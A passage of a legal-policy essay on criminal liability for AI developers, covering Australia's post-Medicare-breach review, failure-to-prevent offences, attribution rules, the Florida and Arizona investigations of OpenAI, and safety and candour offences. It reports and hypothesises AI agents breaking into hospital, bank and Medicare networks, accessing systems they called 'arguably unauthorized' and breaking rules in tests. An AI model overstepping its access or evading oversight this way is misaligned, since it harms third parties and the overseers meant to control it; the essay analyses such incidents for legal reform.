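The Australian government has come closest to adopting the idea. On 24 September 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a review following the Medicare breach. The review was to examine, among other things, whether current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement were "sufficient and effective".

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not published the review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, Information Age reported. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on the AI incident site Bot Mutiny, quotes the government's list. Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department is to consider options for reforming the criminal law, in consultation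 with the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a standalone failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply to a company responsible for developing an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The wording is "and/or", so the government could choose either or both.

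The government accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence, which does not commit it to much. Information Age reported that ministers expected to announce details of new national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them to parliament in 2027. The standards would set safety duties for developers, enforced by a new regulator. According to iTnews, they would bind every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government gave no date for a criminal offence and did not settle its form. As of 23 November, *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) still described the criminal reforms as proposals.

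The Australian wording also differs from the British template on the burden of proof. Under the British Acts, reasonable procedures are a defence that the company must prove. The recommendation instead makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the definition of the crime. If a drafter followed it literally, prosecutors would have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt, and the offence would lose the reversed burden, the feature that Slabe values most. The recommendation is one line in a list, not a draft law, and its drafters may not have intended this. If they wanted to reverse the burden, they could copy Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, in force since September 2024, under which the company must prove that its procedures were adequate.

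Information Age reported that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun helps explain the appeal of a failure-to-prevent offence. Under the identification doctrine, a company benefits if its directors did not know what its system could do. If the company had to prove that it took reasonable precautions, their ignorance would help only if it could also show that it had taken sensible steps to find out.

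Australian lawyers were more cautious. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's interest but expected "problems of proof", including whether a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be more useful. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer whom Taylor interviewed, questioned whether criminal law could hold a company to account for behaviour that may be unpredictable.

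A company could answer Singh's point with the defence. If nobody could have foreseen what the system did, and the company had tested it properly, its precautions were probably reasonable and it should be acquitted. But a developer that knows its models sometimes behave unpredictably can foresee that they may do so again, and a court could still ask why it gave such a model internet access.

### What the reversed burden would achieve

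The best argument for a failure-to-prevent offence is that the developer has to bring its safety records to court and explain them, so prosecutors no longer have to find them. Whether its safeguards were reasonable depends on what its tests found, who saw the results and what it spent on fixing the problems, all of which these records would cover. Slabe says the case would become "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public".

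The difference in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If jurors hear experts on both sides and think the safeguards are as likely to have been reasonable as not, they must acquit on a manslaughter charge but convict on a failure-to-prevent charge, where the company has to show that its safeguards were more likely than not reasonable. Evenly balanced evidence may be fairly common in AI cases, because experts disagree about good practice.

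Even with the burden reversed, prosecutors must still prove which system did the harm and whose it was, and the company may hold that evidence too. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. The offence therefore depends on requiring developers to report incidents, which the Australian review also recommended. But the same review suggested exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents promptly. Depending on how the government wrote them, these protections could prevent a developer's own report from being used as evidence against it.

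A second advantage is that careful companies are acquitted. Testing and monitoring make a developer's model safer and also build its defence. Strict liability offers no such reward, because a careful company and a careless one are equally guilty. The reward is also easier for a board to understand than the risk of a manslaughter charge, since the bar for manslaughter is so high that a merely careless company can expect to stay below it. Slabe accepts that offences like this "rarely produce convictions" and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves. That aim is sensible, but success is hard to measure, because a lack of prosecutions could mean either that companies have improved or that nobody is enforcing the law.

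The offence could also cover harms that corporate manslaughter leaves out, such as injuries, cancelled operations, stolen data and businesses' financial losses. Slabe says that a criminal court should decide whether OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's precautions were reasonable in their recent incidents, none of which killed anyone.

### Should a company have to prove its innocence?

The reversed burden is also the easiest feature for critics to attack, because a jury would have to convict a company even if it thought the company might well have behaved properly.

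Defenders of a reversed burden of proof can point out that Parliament has already accepted one for bribery, tax evasion and fraud, that a company cannot go to prison, and that the company is best placed to show what precautions it took. Courts have allowed some reversed burdens and cut down others, so an AI offence might not survive a challenge intact.

However, the comparison with bribery is weaker than it looks. In a bribery case, the prosecution has already proved beyond reasonable doubt that someone working for the company committed a crime, and the company has to show only that it should not share the blame. In an AI case there may be no other wrongdoer, and the company would then have to disprove its own lack of care, which is the only wrong in the case.

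Slabe's reasoning adds to the difficulty. He wants a conviction to condemn the company publicly, and he notes that American courts presume a requirement of fault where penalties and stigma are severe. The more a conviction condemns a company, the harder it is to justify convicting when the jury is undecided. Slabe could correctly reply that his offence does require fault and only changes who has to prove it, but this will not satisfy people who think the prosecution should have to prove fault.

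A compromise would be to give the company an evidential burden. It would have to produce evidence that its precautions were reasonable, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were not. The Supreme Court took much the same approach in *Park*, which Slabe cites, where the officer had to produce evidence that he was powerless but the government kept the burden of proving guilt. This compromise would still bring many of the company's documents into court, but fewer than Slabe's version would, because a company that needs only to raise a doubt can present just its most flattering test results.

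### An offence without anyone's crime

In the existing offences, requiring a crime by an associated person also separates wrongful events from unfortunate ones. Bribes and frauds are wrong in themselves, so a court need not ask whether a company ought to have prevented them. But people and companies lawfully harm each other all the time. An AI trading system might ruin a competitor by making better trades. A medical model might correctly recommend a drug that kills one patient in ten thousand, and the patient might die. If harm above a threshold were enough for the offence, the developer in both cases would have to justify its precautions in a criminal court. It would probably succeed, but an innocent company might reasonably object to being tried at all.

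One answer is to limit the offence to deaths, serious injuries and major damage to essential services, which would exclude the case of the ruined competitor but still cover that of the patient.

Another option is to cover conduct by an AI system that would be a crime if a person had done it with the necessary state of mind. This would include breaking into a hospital network but not recommending the right drug. The existing Acts already do something similar. Under the Bribery Act, a payment abroad counts even if the briber has too little connection with the United Kingdom for prosecutors to charge him here. For foreign tax evasion, a court asks whether the conduct would have been a crime if the tax had been British. Under an AI offence of this kind, prosecutors would again have to match what the system did against the elements of a crime, a step Slabe designed his offence to avoid. But they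 would have to match only its acts, since the statute would assume the state of mind.

Defenders of Slabe's version can also argue that English law already has corporate crimes that do not depend on another person's crime, such as corporate manslaughter. Health and safety law is an even closer comparison, because prosecutors need not show that any individual committed a crime, and an employer accused of putting people at risk must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Slabe's combination of features is therefore not new, but using it for an offence meant to rank with the gravest corporate crimes would be. The objection gets stronger as the penalty and the label become more severe.

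### The developer's defence in each version

In version 1, a criminal uses the released model to disable the hospital network. Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer built and released the model, and that the model contributed to the forty deaths. They would not need a judge to rule that the developer owed the patients a duty of care. The developer could still dispute causation because of the criminal's part in the events. If that argument failed, it would have to explain why weakening the safeguards was reasonable when its own safety staff had warned against it in writing. Prosecutors would not need to show that the warnings had reached a director, since a company that loses track of such warnings would struggle to prove that its procedures were sound.

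The Australian wording fits this version less well, because it is doubtful whether a model "engages in harmful conduct" when a criminal gives the orders. It probably does if it planned and carried out the attack after a single instruction. If it only answered his questions about the hospital's software, a court might attribute the harmful conduct to him alone.

Version 2 is the simplest case under either wording. The developer's own agent attacks the network, no criminal is involved, and under Slabe's definition an internal test counts as deployment. Prosecutors would also not have to link a test run by a junior team to senior management, which would be their main difficulty under the 2007 Act. The developer might still be acquitted if it had a good system for testing dangerous models and one team ignored it, as Tesco was over the washing powder. That defence would be hard to prove on these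 facts, because the company itself decided to weaken the safeguards.

In version 3 the hospital's engineers stop the attack, so there may be no harm for either offence to punish. The existing failure-to-prevent offences handle near misses better. A person commits bribery by offering a bribe that the official refuses, and can commit fraud by telling a lie that fools nobody, so a company can be guilty of failing to prevent either one even if no money changes hands. Slabe's offence loses this advantage because it starts from harm. An offence based on conduct that would be computer misuse if a person did it would keep the advantage, because a hacker commits that crime by trying to get in, even if he fails. The Law Commission's 2022 option would need rewriting to cover software, but it is a better starting point for version 3.

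The two real incidents are harder to place, because the agents did gain access. Whether they did enough harm would depend on a threshold that nobody has yet proposed. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, he did not directly answer when asked whether the breach would have broken the laws his government is planning.

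## Treating a manager's or an AI system's act as the company's own

A third approach creates no new crimes. Hacking and killing are already crimes, and on this view the law only needs a better rule of attribution, which decides whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Britain recently replaced the identification doctrine with a wider rule, and American courts have used a much wider one for over a century.

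### The British senior manager rule

Section 196 of the 2023 Act made an organisation guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, if a senior manager committed them. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it on 29 June 2026 and extended the rule to every offence. According to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary, the organisation is guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits it while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority".

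The definition of a senior manager is almost the same as in the 2007 Act, and it depends on what people do, not on their titles. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's briefing, suggests it could include regional managers, senior project managers and heads of divisions. Horder expects the change to reverse the result of cases like *Andrews Weatherfoil*, in which the Court of Appeal quashed a company's conviction for corruption although its managing director, technical director and housing division manager were all involved. The manager of Tesco's Northwich shop would probably still not count, because one shop among hundreds is not a substantial part of the business.

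A manager has actual authority to do what the company has empowered him to do. He has apparent authority if the company lets outsiders believe he is empowered. A head of research who approves a dangerous test is plainly acting within his authority, while one who uses the company's model at home to pursue a private grudge probably is not. Actual and apparent authority are concepts from civil law. Slaughter and May warn that criminal courts may interpret them differently.

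The company has no defence of reasonable procedures, so if a senior manager commits a crime within his authority, the company is guilty however good its controls were. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that the manager need not intend to benefit the company, which can be guilty even when it is the victim. Horder thought it anomalous that the 2023 Act made good procedures a defence to the failure-to-prevent offence but not to liability under section 196. He also argued that senior managers, unlike directors, answer to superiors inside the company, so convicting the company of their crimes punishes it for someone else's wrong. He would have preferred a general offence of failing to prevent serious crime.

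Section 196 came into force in December 2023, but prosecutors had brought no cases under it by May 2026, so nobody yet knows how the courts will apply it. Parliament did not widen the list of crimes that prosecutors can settle through a deferred prosecution agreement, a court-approved deal that suspends a prosecution while the company pays and reforms. The list consists mainly of economic crimes, so if a senior manager's crime is hacking, prosecutors must either take the company to trial or drop the case.

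### What a senior manager would have to have done

Section 250 treats a senior manager's crime as the company's own, so it applies only if a senior manager has committed a crime. In the hypothetical case, managers received written warnings and the company went ahead with weakened safeguards. That may be reckless, but recklessness is not in itself a crime in English law.

In version 1, where a criminal uses the released model, the manager who approved the release would be an accomplice only if he intended to help someone commit a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a crime is evidence of that intention but does not amount to it. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits better. It makes it a crime to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. If the manager had read and believed a forecast that criminals would use the model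 to break into networks, and released it anyway, he might be guilty, and so might the company. But the warnings in the invented case are that the model could do serious damage, and someone can accept that without thinking misuse likely. The conviction would also be for supplying a hacking tool, which carries at most two years in prison for an individual, and would not mention the forty deaths.

Prosecutors who wanted to bring charges over the deaths would have to consider gross negligence manslaughter. A manager who ignored a serious and obvious risk of death might be guilty of that offence, but the 2007 Act abolished it for companies, and it is not clear whether section 250 brings it back. A court might well be reluctant to let prosecutors use section 250 to avoid the conditions that Parliament attached to corporate manslaughter.

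In version 2, where the developer's own agent attacks during a test, the obvious crimes are unauthorised access to a computer and unauthorised acts that cause serious damage. Both require a person who knows that his act is unauthorised. A manager who approved the test without expecting the agent to attack outsiders lacked that knowledge. But if he learns during the test that the agent is inside the hospital's network and orders the test to continue, he is knowingly causing an unauthorised act and is at least reckless about the damage, so he and the company could both be guilty. If a junior engineer sees the intrusion and tells nobody senior, neither the manager nor the company is guilty on this basis.

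In version 3 the attack fails. If the attacker is the criminal, the manager has still committed the supply offence, because he commits it when he supplies the model. If the attacker is the agent, the manager has again committed no crime unless he ordered the attack or knowingly let it continue.

Section 250 would therefore work best against a developer whose senior staff knew about an attack and allowed it. It would do little if they never found out, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI in July.

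### The American rule

American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this doctrine, known as *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), in *New York Central* (1909), where a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Justice Day reasoned that otherwise "many offenses might go unpunished", in a passage that Horder quotes. A company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed its instructions, as in the *Hilton Hotels* case of 1972, where an appeal court upheld a conviction although the purchasing agent at one hotel had broken company policy.

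American courts have also gone further than English ones in combining what different people knew. In *Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court held that a jury could treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. On that approach, OpenAI knew about its agents' message board as soon as one of its teams did, even if its leaders did not. Other courts have been wary of combining several innocent states of mind into a criminal intention.

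This rule would make it much easier to convict a developer whose junior engineer knowingly let an attack continue. But it would still apply only if an employee committed a crime, and in most of the AI cases that worry people, the harmful act is carried out by software rather than an employee.

### The Florida investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is testing how far existing law extends. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Uthmeier says the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT for help planning the attack.

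Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where on campus he would find the most people (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, on the theory that the company may be a party to the shooting. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be a "principal", as responsible as the person who carried it out, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its policies on reporting crimes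 to the police, and charts of its executives and senior managers on three dates.

Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors must show that a human being or the company itself had a guilty state of mind. Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what", but knowing of a danger is a different level of fault from failing to recognise it. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, so proof that OpenAI's staff should have known of the danger would not be enough. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that prosecutors will look for documents showing that the company knew of a specific risk, received repeated warnings and kept the design anyway. It compares this to the evidence in a recent New Mexico case, in which a jury found Meta civilly liable over harm to children.

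Law professors who spoke to AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, thought the most plausible charges were negligence or recklessness, which are often misdemeanours. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said a conviction without internal documents was possible in theory but would be difficult. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage violence. In a civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

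Uthmeier has since sued OpenAI in a civil court. He filed the case on 1 June, and in late September he asked the court to order the company to stop its development work (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). Earlier in September he proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests he has doubts about the existing law, although he may simply want a more certain route for future cases.

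The criminal investigation has not yet produced a public result. On 1 December, Ikner's lawyers asked a court for the evidence prosecutors had gathered about ChatGPT, and WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* mentions no charge against OpenAI. Ikner's trial is due to start on 8 June 2027.

The Florida case resembles version 1, because a person is accused of the killings. Arizona may provide a test closer to version 2. In November its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. If no person directed the agents, there will be no human offender whom the companies could have aided.

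### Looking for fault in the organisation

Canada and Australia have rules that base a company's fault on how it operates, not only on one person's state of mind. Canada changed its Criminal Code in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners and the prosecution of two managers collapsed. For crimes of negligence, a court can now add together the conduct of several employees, agents or contractors. The company is guilty if the senior officer responsible for that part of its work, or its senior officers collectively, also fell markedly below the standard of care that could have prevented the crime.

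For other crimes, a senior officer must intend at least partly to benefit the company, and must either commit the crime, direct others to commit it, or know about it and fail to take all reasonable steps to stop it. The term "senior officer" can include people quite far down the hierarchy. After a platform collapsed at a Toronto building site in 2009, killing four people, Metron Construction pleaded guilty on the basis that its site supervisor was a senior officer.

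The Canadian rule on negligence would suit version 2 fairly well. Prosecutors could combine the faults of the engineers who weakened the safeguards and the staff who failed to watch the test, then examine how the head of safety supervised them. They would not have to attribute anything to the agent, because the crime would lie in how people set it up. This approach is close to corporate manslaughter, but Canada's offence of criminal negligence also covers bodily harm.

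Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995 goes further by allowing a court to find intention or recklessness in a "corporate culture" that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. Horder asks what should happen if the bad practices were confined to a small part of an otherwise careful company. The Code covers this case because its definition of corporate culture includes attitudes and practices in the part of the company where the activity took place. But Horder's objection that such a company may not deserve to be labelled an offender remains, and it would apply strongly to a large developer with one reckless research team.

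The legal scholar Elise Bant has developed a related idea, systems intentionality, under which a company's systems and processes can show what it intends. If a bank's sales system regularly leads staff to mislead customers, and the bank keeps the system, a court may infer that the bank intends it to work that way. Similarly, if a developer rewarded a model for getting past obstacles, saw it break rules in repeated tests, and carried on, a court could infer at least recklessness, even if no single employee knew all the facts.

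Horder replies that a culture or system is a continuing state of affairs, whereas a crime such as fraud is an act at a particular time and place. So a system may explain why someone committed fraud, but it cannot be the fraud itself. This is a serious problem for AI cases, because the AI system often performs the particular act. The Australian Code attributes acts to a company only when an employee, agent or officer performs them, and a court would have to stretch those words to cover software.

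### The AI system as an employee

To fill that gap, Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. He worries that companies will otherwise escape liability by automating. American law could convict a company if its human tester broke into a hospital's network on its behalf, but there would be no crime if the company gave the same job to an AI agent, even though the hospital suffered the same attack.

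Most crimes also require a state of mind, and two of Diamantis's earlier papers propose ways to attribute one to a company. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he proposes that jurors infer what the company as a whole knew or intended from its conduct and the surrounding circumstances, much as they would for a person, instead of searching for one guilty employee. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he applies the philosophical theory that a tool can be part of someone's mind. The standard example is a man with memory loss who relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory. In the same way, software that does the thinking employees would otherwise do could be part of the company's mind.

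These approaches could lead to different results in the Hugging Face case. If the agents were part of OpenAI's mind, the log entry in which an agent called the access "arguably unauthorized" would be evidence of what OpenAI itself knew. If jurors judged the company as a whole, they would also consider what its staff had seen, its rules and how quickly it acted. The whole-company approach seems safer, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and it would be odd to convict a company mainly on such evidence.

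Slabe's reasons for preferring a new offence raise three objections to this approach. The first is that prosecutors would have to fit an AI system's conduct to crimes written for humans. Diamantis could answer that jurors already infer states of mind from conduct, and that keeping the existing crimes would prevent developers from being tried for lawful harm, such as ruining a competitor by making better trades.

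The second objection is that the company should answer for its own failure, not for what the AI did. Diamantis's test partly answers this objection, because a company that controls an AI system and profits from it is involved in what the system does. But control over an AI system is a matter of degree. A developer can decide how to train an agent and when to switch it off, and still fail to predict what it will do in between. The comparison between AI systems and employees has the same weakness, though employers cannot predict everything their staff will do either.

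The third and strongest objection is that a careful company could be convicted. Good precautions are no defence under American law, although an effective compliance programme can reduce the fine and prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to charge. Diamantis could rely on the whole-company approach, under which strong safeguards would be evidence that the company had no guilty state of mind. Alternatively, a legislature could add a due diligence defence, which Horder says the English scholar G. R. Sullivan proposed for vicarious corporate liability generally. The result would be much like Slabe's offence, except that prosecutors would still have to prove conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

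The employee comparison works best in version 2 of the invented case, where the developer controls the agent and uses it for its own research. The agent easily meets the test, and the main dispute would be about the company's state of mind. In version 1 the criminal gives the instructions. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still monitor him and cut him off, and it earns money from his use, so a court might find enough control and benefit. If he runs a downloaded copy on his own machine, the developer has almost no control left, and calling the model its employee would be a fiction.

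In version 3, comparing the agent to an employee has an advantage over Slabe's offence, which is triggered by harm. A failed attempt at hacking is already a crime, so the developer could be guilty of it if the law treated the agent as an employee.

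## The case for safety offences or civil liability instead

The developer in the invented case makes the same decision in all three versions, but under most of the offences described so far, its guilt depends on what happens afterwards. Some critics would punish the unsafe decision itself, even if no one is hurt. Others would rely on the civil courts and make the developer pay for any damage its system causes, regardless of fault.

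### The duty not to expose people to risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 already lets British prosecutors punish unsafe conduct before it hurts anyone. So far as is reasonably practicable, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees (section 2) and run its business without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety (section 3). Breaching either duty is a crime under section 33, and the fine has no upper limit. Unlike with corporate manslaughter, individuals can also be convicted. Under section 37, a director or manager is guilty too if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance or through their neglect, and can be imprisoned for up to two years.

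"Reasonably practicable" has had a settled meaning since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The leading case on risk concerned the Science Museum in London, where inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the water of the air-conditioning system. The trustees argued that the prosecution had to prove that the bacteria had got into the air outside, where passers-by could have breathed them in. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that a risk is a possibility of danger, so it was enough that the bacteria might have escaped. The House of Lords added in *Chargot* (2008) that the prosecution need prove only exposure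 to a risk, which must be real rather than fanciful. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

Section 3 applies beyond factories and building sites. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. An AI developer that runs a hacking model with weak safeguards could plausibly be exposing hospital patients to risk in the same legal sense. Prosecutors would not have to prove a duty of care in negligence, a gross breach or any failing by senior management. They could also bring charges under both Acts, because section 19 of the 2007 Act allows a jury to consider both in one trial.

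But section 3 protects only health and safety. It doesn't cover stolen data or emptied bank accounts, and it very probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. The Act also relies on inspectors who can recognise dangerous practices, and the Health and Safety Executive's inspectors know much less about language models than about physical hazards such as unsafe scaffolding.

### Driverless cars and the duty to tell the truth

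British law reformers have already had to decide who should be held responsible when software kills someone, because they had to plan for driverless cars. In a joint 2018 consultation paper, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission thought the 2007 corporate manslaughter Act could apply to a company that develops an automated driving system, since such a company supplies goods or services and so clearly owes a duty of care. They also saw the familiar problems that the Act doesn't cover serious injuries and may be hard to use against a large multinational.

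The Commissions had in mind wrongs such as claiming to have run tests that never took place, suppressing poor results, and disabling safety features to increase profits. All of these have close counterparts in AI development. The Commissions mentioned a general duty of safety and a failure-to-prevent offence as possible models for a new offence. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (Reichman and Gallagher, 2019) said the second could be "a radical departure", because the existing failure-to-prevent offences concerned only financial crime.

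In their final report of January 2022, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended neither. They aimed for a "no-blame safety culture" in which companies learn from mistakes. If a car broke the rules of the road while driving itself, a regulator would deal with the company through measures such as civil penalties, compliance orders or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of authorisation. The Commissions did not think it right to prosecute a company for its vehicle's behaviour simply because a human driver would have been prosecuted. This is the opposite of Diamantis's view that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee.

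A no-blame system works only if the regulator gets honest information, so the Commissions kept the criminal law for companies that mislead the regulator. Parliament adopted this plan in section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A company responsible for a self-driving vehicle commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information that matters to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters the information to keep the truth from the government commits a further offence, to which that defence does not apply. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

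Some manufacturers wanted prosecutors to have to prove dishonesty or an intent to deceive. The Commissions refused to require this for the company's own offence. The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), which analyses the responses they received, explains that they did so because it is often difficult to prove what a company "knows". The same difficulty helps large companies under the identification doctrine, and the Commissions avoided it by asking what the company did to make sure its information was right.

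Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds an aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years in prison. It applies if honest information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The Commissions gave the example of a company that hides test results, from tests involving a cyclist and a pedestrian, showing that its car's sensors work badly at night. If the car then hits a tree one night and kills its passengers, they thought the company should be guilty, although no test had involved a tree. They thought it should not be guilty if the car had crashed in daylight for some other reason. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the regulator would have kept the car off the road if it had known about the risk. The company has a defence if it proves that its offence no longer had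 any significant effect on the risk when the crash happened, perhaps because it had since fixed the sensors.

Senior managers and a nominated individual can also be liable under the Act. The Commissions had recommended that a named person sign the safety case, the document in which a company explains why its vehicle is safe, and have to prove due diligence if it turned out to be misleading. Other managers would be guilty only if they had consented to the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. Developers warned the Commissions that the person who best understands a system's dangers may be a technical lead with no management job, so the recommended definition of a senior manager included anyone with a significant role in managing the safety assurance process. A law for AI developers would need a similar definition.

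These offences were not in force when Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, so their value as a model lies in their design. Britain has no equivalent system of authorisation for general AI models, so there is no authorising body to which a developer must tell the truth. A duty of candour also leaves a large gap, because a developer that frankly told a regulator about its safety staff's warnings and released the model anyway would commit no offence under a law like this one. It would be up to the regulator to stop the release.

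### Offences of risk written for software

Singapore came close to a general solution earlier than most countries, when a committee reviewing its Penal Code drafted two offences for computer programs in 2018. The first would have applied to anyone who endangered people by rashly or negligently making, altering or using a program, even if nobody was hurt. The second would have applied to a person in charge of a program likely to cause injury, or danger or annoyance to the public, who knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Each would have carried up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars. The committee did not press for immediate legislation because it wanted the government to develop a wider framework for AI, and feared that being the first country to act might drive leading AI companies elsewhere.

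A law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law returned to the drafts in 2021. It thought they did not make clear enough what a person would have to do to comply, and it considered a duty modelled on workplace safety legislation as another option. The word "annoyance" in the drafts is an obvious problem, since it could make the owner of almost any faulty program a criminal. But the fine is too small to matter to a large developer.

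Britain's House of Lords voted on 18 March 2026 to add chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to the law firm RPC's commentary, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a company would commit a crime by developing or supplying a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For child users, the offences would also cover pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-injury, eating disorders or bullying. Companies would have to assess and address the risks before release, and offenders could face up to five years in prison.

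The amendments still needed the agreement of the House of Commons, where RPC expected the government to resist them. Ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online services, to cover AI. The amendments show how an offence can target the wrong part of the problem. They depend on what a chatbot writes, so they suit the allegations in Florida better than version 2 of the invented case, where an agent disables a hospital network without producing any forbidden text.

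Australia's option of criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" would avoid that limitation, because the crime would be a serious breach of safety rules. Information Age reports that the planned regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The new option would presumably make the worst of these breaches criminal.

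Late notification shows the advantage. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach at least four weeks before the company told the Australian government. If the law had set a deadline for notification, a prosecutor could have proved that the company missed it from two dates and an email. The Australian Federal Police say they have received no formal report of a crime over the incident and have not begun a criminal investigation. The plan would need skilled people to test models and investigate incidents, and the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them.

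### Why punish before the catastrophe?

One argument for safety offences is that punishing deaths makes the penalty depend on luck. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, made this point in response to the Law Commissions' work on driverless cars. A driver who fiddles with the car radio may get penalty points and a modest fine, but if the same act kills someone, the driver may go to prison for several years. The Bar Council called this difference irrational, but accepted that it is part of how people judge right and wrong. Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, wanted any heavier penalty to depend on the risk the company had created. On its reasoning, a company that hid a deadly fault but was found out before anyone died could deserve a worse punishment than one whose minor fault killed someone by bad luck.

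Another argument for safety offences is that they can apply before an AI catastrophe happens. A developer that can be punished only after a disaster can cut corners for years without penalty, and if the disaster is large enough, the company may not survive to pay a fine. Safety offences let a regulator act on near misses, of which there were several in 2026. Investigators and courts would also learn how developers work before they had to deal with a case involving many deaths.

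Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, discusses offences of this kind, such as releasing a system that can keep learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards. Courts would no longer have to trace a harm through many people's decisions and a system that nobody fully understands. She also warns that lawmakers might criminalise too much, and that developers might stop improving systems' ability to learn, which is useful as well as risky.

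The most serious objection to a safety offence is that it seems too weak once people have died. If forty patients died and the developer was convicted of exposing them to risk, its crime would have the same name as that of a museum whose water made nobody ill. The aggravated offence in the 2024 Act answers this well. A company commits a crime when it misleads the government, and a more serious one if the hidden danger kills someone. The Bar Council suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that a company that had hidden a danger would face the severe punishment unless it proved that no death or serious injury had resulted. The law firm Kennedys would have left the matter to judges at sentencing. A statute on AI could use the Act's two-stage structure for unsafe releases as well as for misleading the government.

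Another objection is that punishing near misses gives companies a reason to hide them. Punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself would reduce that temptation, which is the best reason to copy the candour offences. But Britain's car industry body and the law firm Mills & Reeve warned that companies could also avoid liability by pushing decisions down to junior staff or splitting up the work so that senior managers knew nothing. MPs made a similar complaint about the draft Corporate Manslaughter Bill in 2005.

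### Making the developer pay, at fault or not

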